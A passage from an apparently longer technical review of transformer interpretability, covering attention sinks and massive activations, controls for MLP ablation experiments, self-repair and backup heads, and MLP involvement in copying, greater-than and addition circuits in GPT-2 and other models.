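GPT-2 small does depend on MLP0 for its sink, by a route that Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out in detail. GPT-2 adds a learned constant $b_Q$ to each head's query. When we multiply out the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$, one of the terms is

$$\Delta_j = b_Q\,(\hat{x}_j W_K)^\top$$

The query bias adds the term $b_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$ to the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$, where $x_j$ is the attention layer's input at position $j$, written as a row vector. This term does not depend on $i$, so it raises or lowers the score for position $j$ equally for every later position. It is unusually large at the first position because MLP0 turns that position's embedding into a vector with very large values in a few entries, and in most layers $b_Q W_K^\top$ is also large in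 those entries.

They tested this account on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from ordinary language, mathematics problems and code. They measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of each text to the first position, across all heads in blocks 3 to 10.

| Change to the model | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 |
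| Use the second position's embedding at the first position | 0.017 |
| Swap the raw embeddings of positions 1 and 2 after MLP0 | 0.557 |
| Swap the MLP-processed embeddings of positions 1 and 2 after MLP0 | 0.035 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip all MLP layers | 0.283 |

The most informative comparison, between the two swaps, shows that later heads respond to the processed signal and hardly at all to the raw one. The sink also depends only on the first word's position, not on which word it is.

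The last row comes closest to testing whether attention heads are enough. Removing every MLP layer roughly halves the attention on the sink, to 0.283. That is still far above the 0.034 that uniform attention would give on these texts, so GPT-2 keeps a sizeable sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues skipped every MLP layer because the later ones process the position signal in a similar but weaker way.

### Does losing the large values hurt?

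Sun and colleagues compared setting the massive activations to zero with setting them to their average over 100 sequences. They changed the activations only in the layer where they first appear, then let the rest of the model run. In LLaMA2-13B, perplexity (the exponential of the average cross-entropy) on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729 with zeros and stayed at 4.88 with averages. In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while averages left accuracy at 68.94%. The model therefore needs these values but does not use them to carry information about the text.

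As a control, they set the same number of median-sized entries to zero, which did no harm. This control matches the number of entries changed but not the size of the change. Zeroing four entries of 0.2 moves the residual stream by a distance of 0.4, while zeroing the four largest entries in LLaMA2-7B moves it by about 3,200, so the comparison between zeros and averages is stronger evidence.

The damage does not generalise to all models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more, with a special beginning-of-sequence token in front of each text. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

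| Model | Intact | Large values set to zero | Set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Zeroing massive activations in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B changed perplexity by no more than 0.15 on any of three datasets. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. They also found that Gemma-7B has massive activations only when the text starts with the beginning-of-sequence token, so experimenters should report whether they used one.

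Perplexity can help detect this kind of damage. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size. Mistral's perplexity of 26 million is far above that, so the model has become confidently wrong, which missing information alone would not explain. For GPT-2 small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, equal probabilities would give a cross-entropy of 10.8 nats. If ablating all the MLP layers raises the loss above that, at least part of the damage is unrelated to the task.

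The results suggest that losing the sink is a smaller problem in GPT-2 than in the Llama models, but they do not rule out a problem. Owen and colleagues changed the values in only one layer, so later MLP layers could rebuild part of the signal. Nothing can rebuild it when every MLP layer is ablated.

A model's reliance on these values comes from its trained weights, and language modelling does not require it. Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value for each head to attend to. It performed as well as the standard model and developed no massive activations. Researchers still debate how closely the values and the sinks are linked. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that a different normalization can suppress the large values while the sinks remain, and *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* questions whether the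 values are the main cause of the sinks. Someone ablating an existing model doesn't need to settle this, because the two often disappear together.

### Exempting the first token

The simplest control is to leave all MLP layers running at the first position and ablate them everywhere else. If the model recovers, the loss of the attention sink caused the collapse.

This control doesn't weaken the test if every prompt starts with the same special token. The first position can attend only to itself, so everything in its residual stream depends on the first token alone. The MLP outputs there are therefore the same on every prompt, and leaving them in place is identical to replacing them with their means. The heads then receive no information about the current prompt from the MLP layers. If the first token varies, the heads can still use whatever the MLP layers compute from that one token.

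The exemption should cover every MLP layer, not just the one that writes the large values. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, that layer in Llama 2 7B produces them only when its input points in a particular direction, so ablating earlier MLP layers at the same position might stop it from producing them.

In some models, exempting the first token is not enough. LLaMA2-7B also stores large values at the first full stop or line break, and Mistral-7B stores them at several punctuation marks and at words such as "and" or "of". A full stop can attend to the whole sentence before it, so leaving its MLP layers on would let information about the names back in. Using a separate mean for those positions is better, because it keeps the large constant and removes the rest. Owen and colleagues used one average for first tokens and another for all other tokens with large values.

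Using a single mean over all positions doesn't work, because it removes the sink and also disturbs the rest of the text. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a value of 2,557 at the first token contributes about 2.6 to the mean. Substituting that mean removes 99.9% of the value at the first token and gives every other token an entry 13 times the size of the median one.

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, used a related comparison to trace a sharp rise in loss to the first token. In LLaMA2-13B, MLP3 writes the first token's large vector almost entirely in directions that have little influence on the logits. Removing those directions from the whole residual stream raised the loss sharply. Exchanging the components in those directions between texts changed every token except the first, which is the same in all texts, and the loss no longer rose sharply. Removing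 the directions only at the first token raised the loss sharply again.

The experimenter can also check for a lost attention sink by comparing how much weight each head gives the first token before and after the ablation. If that weight falls by a similar amount on all kinds of text, the ablation has probably removed the sink. This check doesn't restore anything to the ablated model, but the result can be ambiguous, because an MLP layer that helps with IOI could also work by moving attention from the first token to a name. Forcing the model to use attention patterns saved from the intact model would restore the sink, but those patterns may already pick out the correct name.

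Cancedda also reports that when the first token's directions were filtered out after layer 3, LLaMA2-13B responded to a prompt about watching grizzly bears with strings of fragments such as "the 15, the 16, the 15". Cancedda suggests that heads which normally attend to the sink were copying from other tokens instead. In a test of copying, this could make the heads look either better or worse at the task than they are.

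### Inputs unlike any in training

Even when MLP0 and the first token are intact, removing many MLPs leaves a residual stream unlike those in training. The stream is a running sum, so each removed output is missing from the input of every later layer. Removing only one MLP may leave a stream that still resembles those in training.

At the start of block 11, GPT-2 small's stream is the sum of the embedding, 11 attention outputs and 11 MLP outputs. Suppose, for simplicity, that these 23 vectors have equal length and are all at right angles to each other. The cosine between the intact stream and one that lacks $r$ of them is then $\sqrt{(23-r)/23}$. Normalization removes differences in length, so only the change in direction affects the next layer's input.

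| MLP outputs set to zero | Cosine with the intact stream | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 12° |
| 4 | 0.91 | 25° |
| 11 | 0.72 | 44° |

Mean ablation does less harm on this measure. If half of each MLP output's squared length comes from its average, replacing all 11 outputs with their means gives an angle of 29°. The real change could be larger in either case, because the attention layers also produce different outputs when their inputs change. Mean ablation can still cause spoofing because, although each mean comes from intact runs, those runs never contained 11 constant MLP outputs together.

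The damage from such a change depends on the directions involved as well as on the angle. As a baseline for the other filters, Cancedda removed a random tenth of all directions from LLaMA2-13B's stream after layer 3, which turns a vector by about 18° on average. In the published example, the model answered the same grizzly-bear prompt by repeating a sentence about the most beautiful thing that has ever been. When another filter removed a tenth of the directions but spared those that the sink uses, the model wrote a sensible paragraph about grizzly bears. These are single samples, but they agree with the loss measurements. At layer 12, removing a quarter of the directions while sparing the sink raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

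Damage caused by unfamiliar inputs usually can't be traced to any one layer. It grows as more MLP layers are ablated, whether the experimenter starts from the first layer or the last, and it varies considerably with the value used to replace the MLP outputs. Using trained constants as replacements should undo part of the damage. These signs are not conclusive, because MLP layers that work together on the task could produce the same pattern.

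### A disturbance of equal size

A more direct control disturbs the stream as much as the ablation does but leaves the MLP outputs in it. Let $m$ be an MLP output in the intact run and $c$ its replacement, so that the ablation moves the stream by $c - m$. In the control run, the layer instead outputs

$$m + \frac{\lVert c - m \rVert}{\lVert u \rVert}\, u$$

where $u$ is a vector unrelated to the prompt. The added part is exactly as long as the change that the ablation makes. If the model still solves IOI in the control run but fails after the ablation, the size of the disturbance does not explain the failure. If it fails in both, the ablation has not shown that the heads needed the MLP layers' information.

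The choice of $u$ affects how strict the control is. A random direction in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions will mostly miss the directions that later layers read, so the control may do too little damage and make the ablation look more specific than it is. The difference between the layer's outputs on two other prompts is a stricter control, because later layers do read those directions. But it also adds misleading content, so if those prompts contain names, the model may fail because it has received the wrong names. If the ablation does more damage than both controls, that is good evidence that the missing information matters.

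Because the control preserves the MLP outputs, it can show that the model tolerates noise of a certain size added to a normal signal, but not that the model would tolerate the same noise without that signal.

### Testing an unrelated task

Comparing accuracy on IOI and a control task in the same ablated model is fair only if the two tasks have similar logit differences in the intact model. Suppose an ablation lowers every logit difference by 4, whatever the task. IOI starts at 3.56 and fails, while a control task that starts at 8 still succeeds. An experimenter who compared only accuracies would wrongly conclude that the MLP layers matter for IOI in particular. Comparing the drops in logit difference, or choosing control examples that start near 3.56, avoids this mistake.

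Continuing a repeated random sequence has some of the same requirements as IOI, including recognisable tokens and a working attention sink. If the model can still continue the sequence without its MLP layers but fails at IOI, the control can show that the failure is specific to names. If it fails at both, the MLP layers may supply something both tasks need, so the control cannot show that they are irrelevant to names.

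### What the controls mean for the IOI result

Not all of these mechanisms apply to Wang and colleagues' joint knockout of MLP1 to MLP11. MLP0 kept running, so later heads still received its output for each token. The replacement averages were also specific to each template. If a template always opens with the same word, the averages at the first position equal the original outputs. The first token's residual stream is then unchanged, so a missing sink signal is not a plausible cause.

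The failure could still come from unfamiliar inputs, from losing the further processing of single words that McDougall and colleagues' results point to, or from losing something the task needs that the later MLP layers compute from the sentence. An extended version of the lookup table could separate the last two. For each word, the experimenter would record the outputs of all 12 MLP layers in a run where heads can attend only to that word and the first token, then insert those outputs at the word's position in the IOI sentence. The heads would then receive everything the MLP layers compute from each word separately, but nothing they compute from the words together. If the model still chose Mary, attention alone would be comparing the names, though it would rely heavily on the MLP layers to process each one.

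## When a prediction survives although MLPs contribute to it

A prediction can survive MLP ablation even though MLPs contribute to it, because the averaged MLP outputs still carry information about the answer, because the metric misses the damage, or because the rest of the model compensates for what was removed. As an example of compensation, suppose MLP9 adds 2 to the lead of "Mary" over "John" in the intact model, but ablating it lowers the lead by only 0.2. The other 1.8 could come from a head that now adds more to "Mary", from a later MLP layer that now lowers "Mary" less than before, or from the final normalization, which scales up what remains. The 0.2 drop correctly measures MLP9's total effect, but it understates what MLP9 adds in the intact model.

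Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's direct effect on that logit. For Mary's lead, the formula gives $-0.2 - (-2) = 1.8$.

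### Replacement and erasure

A toy model in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows two different ways an ablation can have no effect. One component outputs $x$, which equals a number $u$ set by the prompt. A later component adds $f$, so the final output is $y = x + f$.

| Later component | Intact run ($x = u$) | Ablated run ($x = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: $f = -x$ | $y = 0$ | $y = 0$ |
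| Self-repair: $f = 0$ if $x = u$, otherwise $f = u$ | $y = u$ | $y = u$ |

With erasure, the later component cancels $x$, so $x$ never affects the output. With self-repair, $x$ supplies the whole output in the intact run, and the later component supplies it when $x$ is missing. Ablating $x$ has zero effect in both cases, so the experimenter can't use the size of the effect to tell them apart.

In real models, the cancellation is usually partial. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later component that responds to it subtracts 0.7. Removing the early component lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too. They call this anti-erasure and count it as self-repair, although no other component has taken over the removed one's role.

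### What ablating attention layers showed

McGrath and colleagues looked for both patterns in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model, using 1,209 prompts that each ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output at the last token with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. Before and after each ablation, they measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the token the intact model ranked first.

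"The Hydra Effect" reports that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the leading token's logit by less than the layer's own direct effect. In two examples, ablating an attention layer made a later one, attention layer 20, contribute much more than before. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. In the intact model, late MLP layers often lowered the leading token's logit, and they lowered it less after an attention layer promoting that token was ablated.

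Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network. The response was most predictable across prompts for attention layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the direct effects explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. This doesn't mean that the model recovered 92% of the loss. At that depth, nearly all of the response came from MLP layers lowering the leading token's logit less.

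Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 has backup heads because dropout switched off parts of the network during training. The Chinchilla model shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so self-repair can arise without it, though dropout may still encourage it in GPT-2.

### Single heads and single neurons

Ablating a whole attention layer is a large intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B models on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and focused on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely between tokens. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a head that promoted the correct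 token raised that token's logit.

They then traced part of the repair to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, where each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Such a neuron often lowered the correct token's logit in the intact run and lowered it less after the ablation.

The neurons that compensated differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The leading neurons also don't account for the whole response. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layer changed by small amounts that partly cancelled out, so the shares of the top few can add up to more than 100%.

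### How the final normalization hides a loss

The last normalization divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Call this number $S$ in the intact run and $S'$ in the ablated run. If the ablation changes nothing else downstream, the new logit is $(S/S')(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE})$, and subtracting the old one gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

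When the stream gets shorter, $S/S'$ is above 1 and every remaining contribution grows.

The effect can be much larger when the experimenter removes all the MLP outputs. Suppose that at the last token the heads together contribute a vector of length 10 and the MLP layers together contribute a perpendicular vector of length 30. The stream's length is $\sqrt{10^2 + 30^2} = 31.6$. Setting the MLP outputs to zero reduces it to 10, so the normalization magnifies the heads' contribution by a factor of $31.6/10 = 3.16$.

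Suppose the intact model puts Mary 3.16 logits ahead of John, with 1.00 coming from the heads and 2.16 from the MLP layers. After the ablation, the heads' contribution rises from 1.00 to 3.16, so the logit difference is unchanged even though the MLP layers supplied more than two thirds of it in the intact model.

Mean ablation reduces the problem if the MLP layers add much the same vector on every prompt. Suppose the MLP vector, of length 30, is the sum of a constant part of length 24 and a perpendicular part of length 18 that varies with the prompt. Replacing the MLP outputs with their mean leaves a stream of length $\sqrt{10^2 + 24^2} = 26$, so the magnification falls from 3.16 to 1.22. If the heads and MLP layers write in partly opposite directions, removing the MLP outputs can lengthen the stream, and the normalization then shrinks the heads' contribution.

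Magnification by the final normalization changes logit differences and probabilities, but it cannot by itself change which token ranks first, and so cannot change accuracy, unless the model adds a fixed bias after normalizing. Earlier normalizations can affect accuracy because they change the input to the heads, which can change where the heads attend.

For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens when they resampled the head's output, 99% when they replaced it with its mean, and 100% when they set it to zero. Even a ratio slightly above 1 matters, because a head's direct effect is often no more than 1. If two tokens' logits are 10 apart, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to the gap.

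They estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% because some shares were enormous and made the average unstable. They acknowledge that the result might instead mean that normalization outweighs the head's direct effect in about 30% of cases and does little in the rest. The figure is best read as evidence that rescaling by normalization matters, not as an exact share.

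### What carries over to MLP ablation

The formula for rescaling applies to any component that writes to the residual stream, including MLP layers. Erasure takes a different form when the experimenter ablates every MLP layer. The suppressing layers are removed too, so they can't change their output in response to the loss of other layers, and their negative contributions disappear. If the early MLP layers add 2 to the leading token's logit and the late ones subtract 1.5, removing them all lowers the logit by only 0.5, even though both contributions are large.

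It is less clear whether attention heads compensate for ablated MLP layers. McGrath and colleagues also ablated single MLP layers and plotted the compensation, but their figures of 70% and 92% come from attention layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated only heads. Neither study removed all the MLP layers together, which is the experiment that matters most here, so neither shows how much heads would compensate in that case.

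The closest evidence comes from interventions on single MLP neurons. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, setting one or two neurons to the values they had on the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the correct answer's margin. Ahmad and colleagues then tested later neurons and other single directions in the models' outputs, chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth. Of the 81 that the change could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those worked against the neurons that carried the answer. So later components compensate for the loss of an MLP neuron's signal, at least among components chosen this way.

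Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of a later component's response in the cases they checked, while Rushing and Nanda report a figure of 30% for heads, measured as a share of the ablated head's direct effect. The two percentages are therefore not directly comparable. Swapping one neuron's value for another natural one may also change the residual stream's length less than replacing a head's output does. Neither figure predicts how much rescaling would follow from ablating all the MLP layers.

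Layers also oppose each other in unablated models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent blocks add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each block tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written. The average cosine between their contributions was about −0.2, so if two adjacent blocks write vectors of equal length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When Patrawala and colleagues changed how strongly one block contributed, the next block adjusted its correction. In these models, ablating an MLP layer may therefore also remove some of the next block's correction to it.

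They measured each block's attention and MLP layers together and found that both take part in the correction, so the figure of −0.2 reflects both. GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern at all, so the pattern can't explain why GPT-2 small tolerates the loss of most single MLP layers on indirect object identification (IOI). Some other form of compensation could be at work there, but if so, it was not enough to preserve the prediction when Wang and colleagues knocked out MLP1 to MLP11 together.

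### Finding backups by ablating components together

Backup heads are hard to find by ablating one component at a time, because they may do almost nothing until the main heads are gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure each candidate's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with a chosen set of main heads removed. A component's score is the growth in its effect:

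$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \text{ ablated, main heads already gone}) - E(u \text{ ablated, main heads present})$$

Here $E$ is the average squared change in the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. A component that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

They tested this on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had already identified three main name movers and eight backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the mean logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. These are the direct contributions before and after, with everything except the heads worked out by subtraction:

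| Source of Mary's lead over John | Intact | Main name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three main name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Everything else, including MLP layers | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Total, before rounding | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The known backups gained 1.11, and the other heads gained slightly more, 1.17. The other heads' gain probably includes a contribution from the suppressing head 10.7, which has less to suppress once the name movers are gone. So even in the best-known case of backup heads, the known backups provide only about half of the compensation.

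Joint ablation reveals effects that single ablations miss. Removing all eleven name movers and backups lowered the logit difference by 1.30, while their separate effects add up to only 0.67. Gong and colleagues also removed the main heads while fixing the outputs of the eight backups at their values in the intact model, so that the backups couldn't respond. This lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response was supporting the prediction.

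Gong and colleagues' score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best of the standard attribution methods they ran on the intact model. Two other measures that need no ablation did about as well as the score. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the main heads reached 93%, and ranking them by how strongly they attend to the right name from the last word reached 96%. The attention measure works only if the experimenter already knows what name movers do. When Gong and colleagues replaced the main heads with other sets of three that did similar damage, their score's success rate fell to about 40%, so its ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disturbed. The evidence is weaker for other mechanisms, where the score correlated with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests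 but the average correlation was only 0.12.

All of these results concern attention heads. Gong and colleagues also computed the score for 96 groups of MLP neurons in GPT-2 small to check that the method works on other components, but they report no backups among those groups. They also report no test that removes MLP layers, though the method should extend to testing whether heads take over from them.

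### Which component is responsible?

If a prediction survives the removal of a component, researchers can disagree about whether that component was responsible for it. In the intact model, the three main name movers contribute 2.52 to a logit difference of 2.57, but removing them lowers the difference by only 0.28. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component is irrelevant, or important but compensated for, when it has a large direct effect and the model perfectly repairs its loss. They leave the question open.

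McGrath and colleagues suggest using theories of actual causality, which are meant to identify what caused a particular event. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Most people say Suzy's throw was the cause, even though the bottle would have broken without it. In the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's account, her throw counts as a cause because the bottle would have stayed whole if she had not thrown and Billy's stone had still missed, as it did in fact. The equivalent for a transformer is to ablate a component while holding its backups at the outputs they had in the intact model, as Gong and colleagues did. By this standard, the main name movers are responsible for more of the prediction than their removal suggests.

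Gong and colleagues argue instead that a full explanation has to describe how other components take over when one fails, so a circuit that lists only the components active in the intact model is incomplete.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that anything takes over in the first place. In their view, a compensating component already opposes the ablated one in the intact model, and the ablation only releases that opposition. To test this, they varied the signal in the main neurons gradually. They write a later component's contribution to the correct answer as

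$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda = 1$ is the intact signal, $\lambda = 0$ is no signal and $\lambda = -1$ is the opposite signal. A negative $\gamma$ means that the component pulls against the main neurons. If a component has $\text{own} = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -1$, it lowers the right answer by 0.5 in the intact model and raises it by 0.5 after the signal is gone. An experimenter who saw only those two values might conclude that a backup had switched on, although the component followed the same straight line throughout.

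The straight lines predicted intermediate signal strengths fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. The size of $\gamma$ also correlated with how closely the main neuron's output aligned with the later component's input weights, which suggests that the opposition comes from the model's fixed weights. On IOI, seven of the ten testable heads followed the linear relationship, and all seven opposed the ablated signal.

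This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the components they tested. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the components in their true-or-false task by the words they promote or suppress, and they claim the law only for signals between the intact one and its opposite. Gong and colleagues also found that the IOI backups respond gradually as the main heads lose strength, so the two groups disagree more about whether to call a gradual response a backup than about the data.

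If a prediction survives MLP ablation, this supports the claim that attention heads can make it with constant MLP outputs, even if some heads contribute more than usual. This result is not enough to show that MLP layers contribute nothing in the intact model, because heads or normalization may have made up for their loss.

### Controls for hidden losses

Suppose a model keeps 85% of its logit difference after an experimenter ablates every MLP layer. The experimenter should first measure each head's direct effect with and without the ablation. If the heads' total contribution to the logit difference rose from 1.2 to 3.0 after the ablation, the prediction's survival doesn't show that the heads supplied all of it in the intact model. However, direct effects include only what a head writes towards the logits, so they miss a head that compensates by helping another head.

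To separate real growth from magnification, the experimenter can freeze the normalization scale by saving $S$ in the intact run and reusing it in the ablated one. In the example with vectors of length 10 and 30, the heads' contribution would then stay at 1.00, and the logit difference would fall from 3.16 to 1.00. Gong and colleagues first checked that reusing the saved values in an intact run reproduced the original logits.

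Freezing only the last normalization helps the heads very little, since it scales every logit by the same number and so can't change whether Mary or John ranks higher. Freezing all the normalizations also keeps the inputs of later heads from being magnified, but it passes on more information from the intact MLP layers. Reporting the result with and without frozen scales shows how much it depends on this choice.

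The experimenter can find out which heads compensate by using conditional co-ablation with the MLP layers as the removed set. For GPT-2 small, this takes two runs for each of the 144 heads plus two shared runs, or 290 runs over the prompts. Freezing the scales is essential because the score uses squared changes, so a magnification of 3.16 would multiply every head's effect by 10 and make them all look like backups. Even in Gong and colleagues' experiments with heads, freezing the scales raised the ranking's success rate from 94% to 98%.

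If ablating a single MLP layer barely changes the prediction, other components may be compensating for its loss. This can be tested by ablating the layer together with the components whose direct effects rose when it was ablated alone. A joint effect well above the sum of the separate effects suggests compensation, though a saturating softmax can produce the same result.

Finally, the experimenter should report the full cross-entropy on prompts that include some the intact model gets wrong. Suppose the model gives its leading token a probability of 0.6, is right 60% of the time, and puts the other 0.4 on a single rival that is correct otherwise. If removing the late MLP layers raises 0.6 to 0.95 on every prompt, accuracy stays at 60%, but the cross-entropy rises from 0.67 to 1.23 because the model is now overconfident. On just the prompts it gets right, the cross-entropy falls from 0.51 to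 0.05, so the ablation looks like an improvement. McGrath and colleagues used facts that their model could recall, and Ahmad and colleagues kept only statements that their models judged correctly. That is reasonable for studying how a model reaches a right answer, but it can't show the rise in cross-entropy from removing MLP layers that limit the leading token's probability.

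## What MLP ablations have found for copying, arithmetic, factual recall and ordinary text

A model with its MLP layers ablated is most likely to succeed on tasks whose answer already appears in the prompt. Predicting a later year requires comparing candidates with the year in the prompt, addition requires combining two numbers, and factual recall requires supplying a word that the prompt does not contain. Researchers have intervened on the MLP layers in models doing each of these tasks, but their methods differ so much that the percentages are rarely comparable across tasks.

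### Copying names into database queries

Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025), in *TinySQL*, fine-tuned small models to turn English requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A simple prompt contains a request for the type and date from the orders table, followed by a statement defining that table with the columns "type" and "date". The right answer is "SELECT type, date FROM orders". Every name in it comes from the prompt, and the rest is fixed wording, so the task is mostly copying.

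The second level of difficulty adds sorting to the queries, and the third adds functions such as COUNT and MIN, which the request expresses only indirectly, for example with "how many". In some versions, the request also uses synonyms, such as "earnings" for a column called "salary". The smallest model has 33 million parameters, two layers and 16 heads per layer. After training on the synonym versions, it produced exactly the right query 93% of the time at the first level and 86% at the third.

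Harrasse and colleagues left the attention heads intact and replaced MLP outputs with their averages over 200 examples. The first MLP layer played a major role in all the models. On third-level queries, both MLP layers were important, and the models no longer maintained their performance with averaged outputs.

The first MLP layer may do part of the task or only prepare the tokens for the heads, as with MLP0 in GPT-2 small. The failure on third-level queries is evidence that heads are not enough when the MLP outputs are constant, at least for queries that involve more than copying.

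Success on the easier queries would be weaker evidence, because mean ablation is a lenient test on this task. When Harrasse and colleagues used it to search for small sets of heads, keeping just one head out of 32 gave a recovered accuracy of 99.0% on second-level queries. The sets found this way did about as well as random sets of the same size, so the researchers left them out of their main results. The prompts all have much the same structure, so an average over them probably preserves much of the answer's fixed wording.

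They also tested the weaker claim that some heads are enough while the MLP layers keep running. In the model trained on first-level queries, keeping 14 of the 32 heads gave a recovered accuracy of 85.4%, compared with an average of 54.55% for random sets of similar size. A second search could also discard MLP neurons, and it replaced everything discarded with zeros. For the same queries, the resulting circuit kept nine heads and all the MLP neurons in the first layer, and recovered 80.64%.

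The difference between the two kinds of search was even larger in a 24-layer model based on Qwen2.5-0.5B. A search over heads alone found a circuit that used 3.17% of the heads and kept high accuracy. When the search included MLP neurons, the circuit contained 60% to 70% of the model's components. A circuit of heads can therefore look very small because the count leaves out the MLP layers, which are still running in full.

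### Predicting a later year

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) describes a circuit in GPT-2 small that, unlike the IOI circuit, includes MLP layers. The model is given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to continue it with two digits greater than 32. Its score is the total probability it assigns to later years minus the total probability it assigns to the start year and earlier ones. GPT-2 small scored 81.7% on average over 10,000 such sentences.

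Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find the components responsible. They replaced each component's output with its output on a sentence whose start year ended in 01, which makes nearly every end year valid. They made this replacement only on the component's direct path to the logits at the last position. MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest effects. Working backwards from these MLP layers, they found that MLP 9 depended on head 9.1 and MLP 8 depended on six heads in layers 5 to 8.

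The heads and the MLP layers write different things to the residual stream. The heads attend from the last position to the start year, and when Hanna and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by the unembedding matrix, the start year scored highest in the vocabulary. For the sentence above, the heads promote "32", which is wrong. MLP9 and MLP10 instead promote the years after 32, and MLP11 promotes roughly the first 50 of them. If this account is right, holding the four MLP layers constant should make the model tend to repeat the start year.

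They tested the whole circuit by giving the sentence with 01 to everything outside it. The score was 72.7%, or about 89% of the intact score. When only the circuit received 01, the score was −36.6%. The circuit is therefore close to sufficient, and the model fails without it, but it consists of four MLP layers as well as a few heads. The circuit's heads also relied on MLP computation outside the circuit, because they received their normal inputs, which earlier MLP layers had helped to produce.

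These experiments show how GPT-2 small learned to do the task, but they don't rule out that attention could do it. When the attention patterns and MLP outputs are fixed, each token adds its own term to the logits, and the start year is the only token needed for this task. A head multiplies the start year's vector by a fixed matrix, which could in principle store which end years are later than each start year. In GPT-2 small, some heads retrieve the year, but the MLP layers do most of the comparison.

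Later work automated the search for circuits on this task. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cut the search time from hours to seconds and found circuits that fully reproduce the model's behaviour on greater-than, IOI and Python docstrings. But the nodes in these circuits are attention heads, so the search does not show which MLP layers the task needs. Hanna and colleagues' circuit shows that a list of heads can omit a lot.

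### Adding two numbers

Addition differs from greater-than because the answer depends on two numbers in the prompt. It is tempting to conclude that heads can't add when the MLP outputs are constant, since each token then contributes separately to the logits. That conclusion is wrong. Suppose the model gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$2c(a+b) - c^2 = 2ca + 2cb - c^2$$

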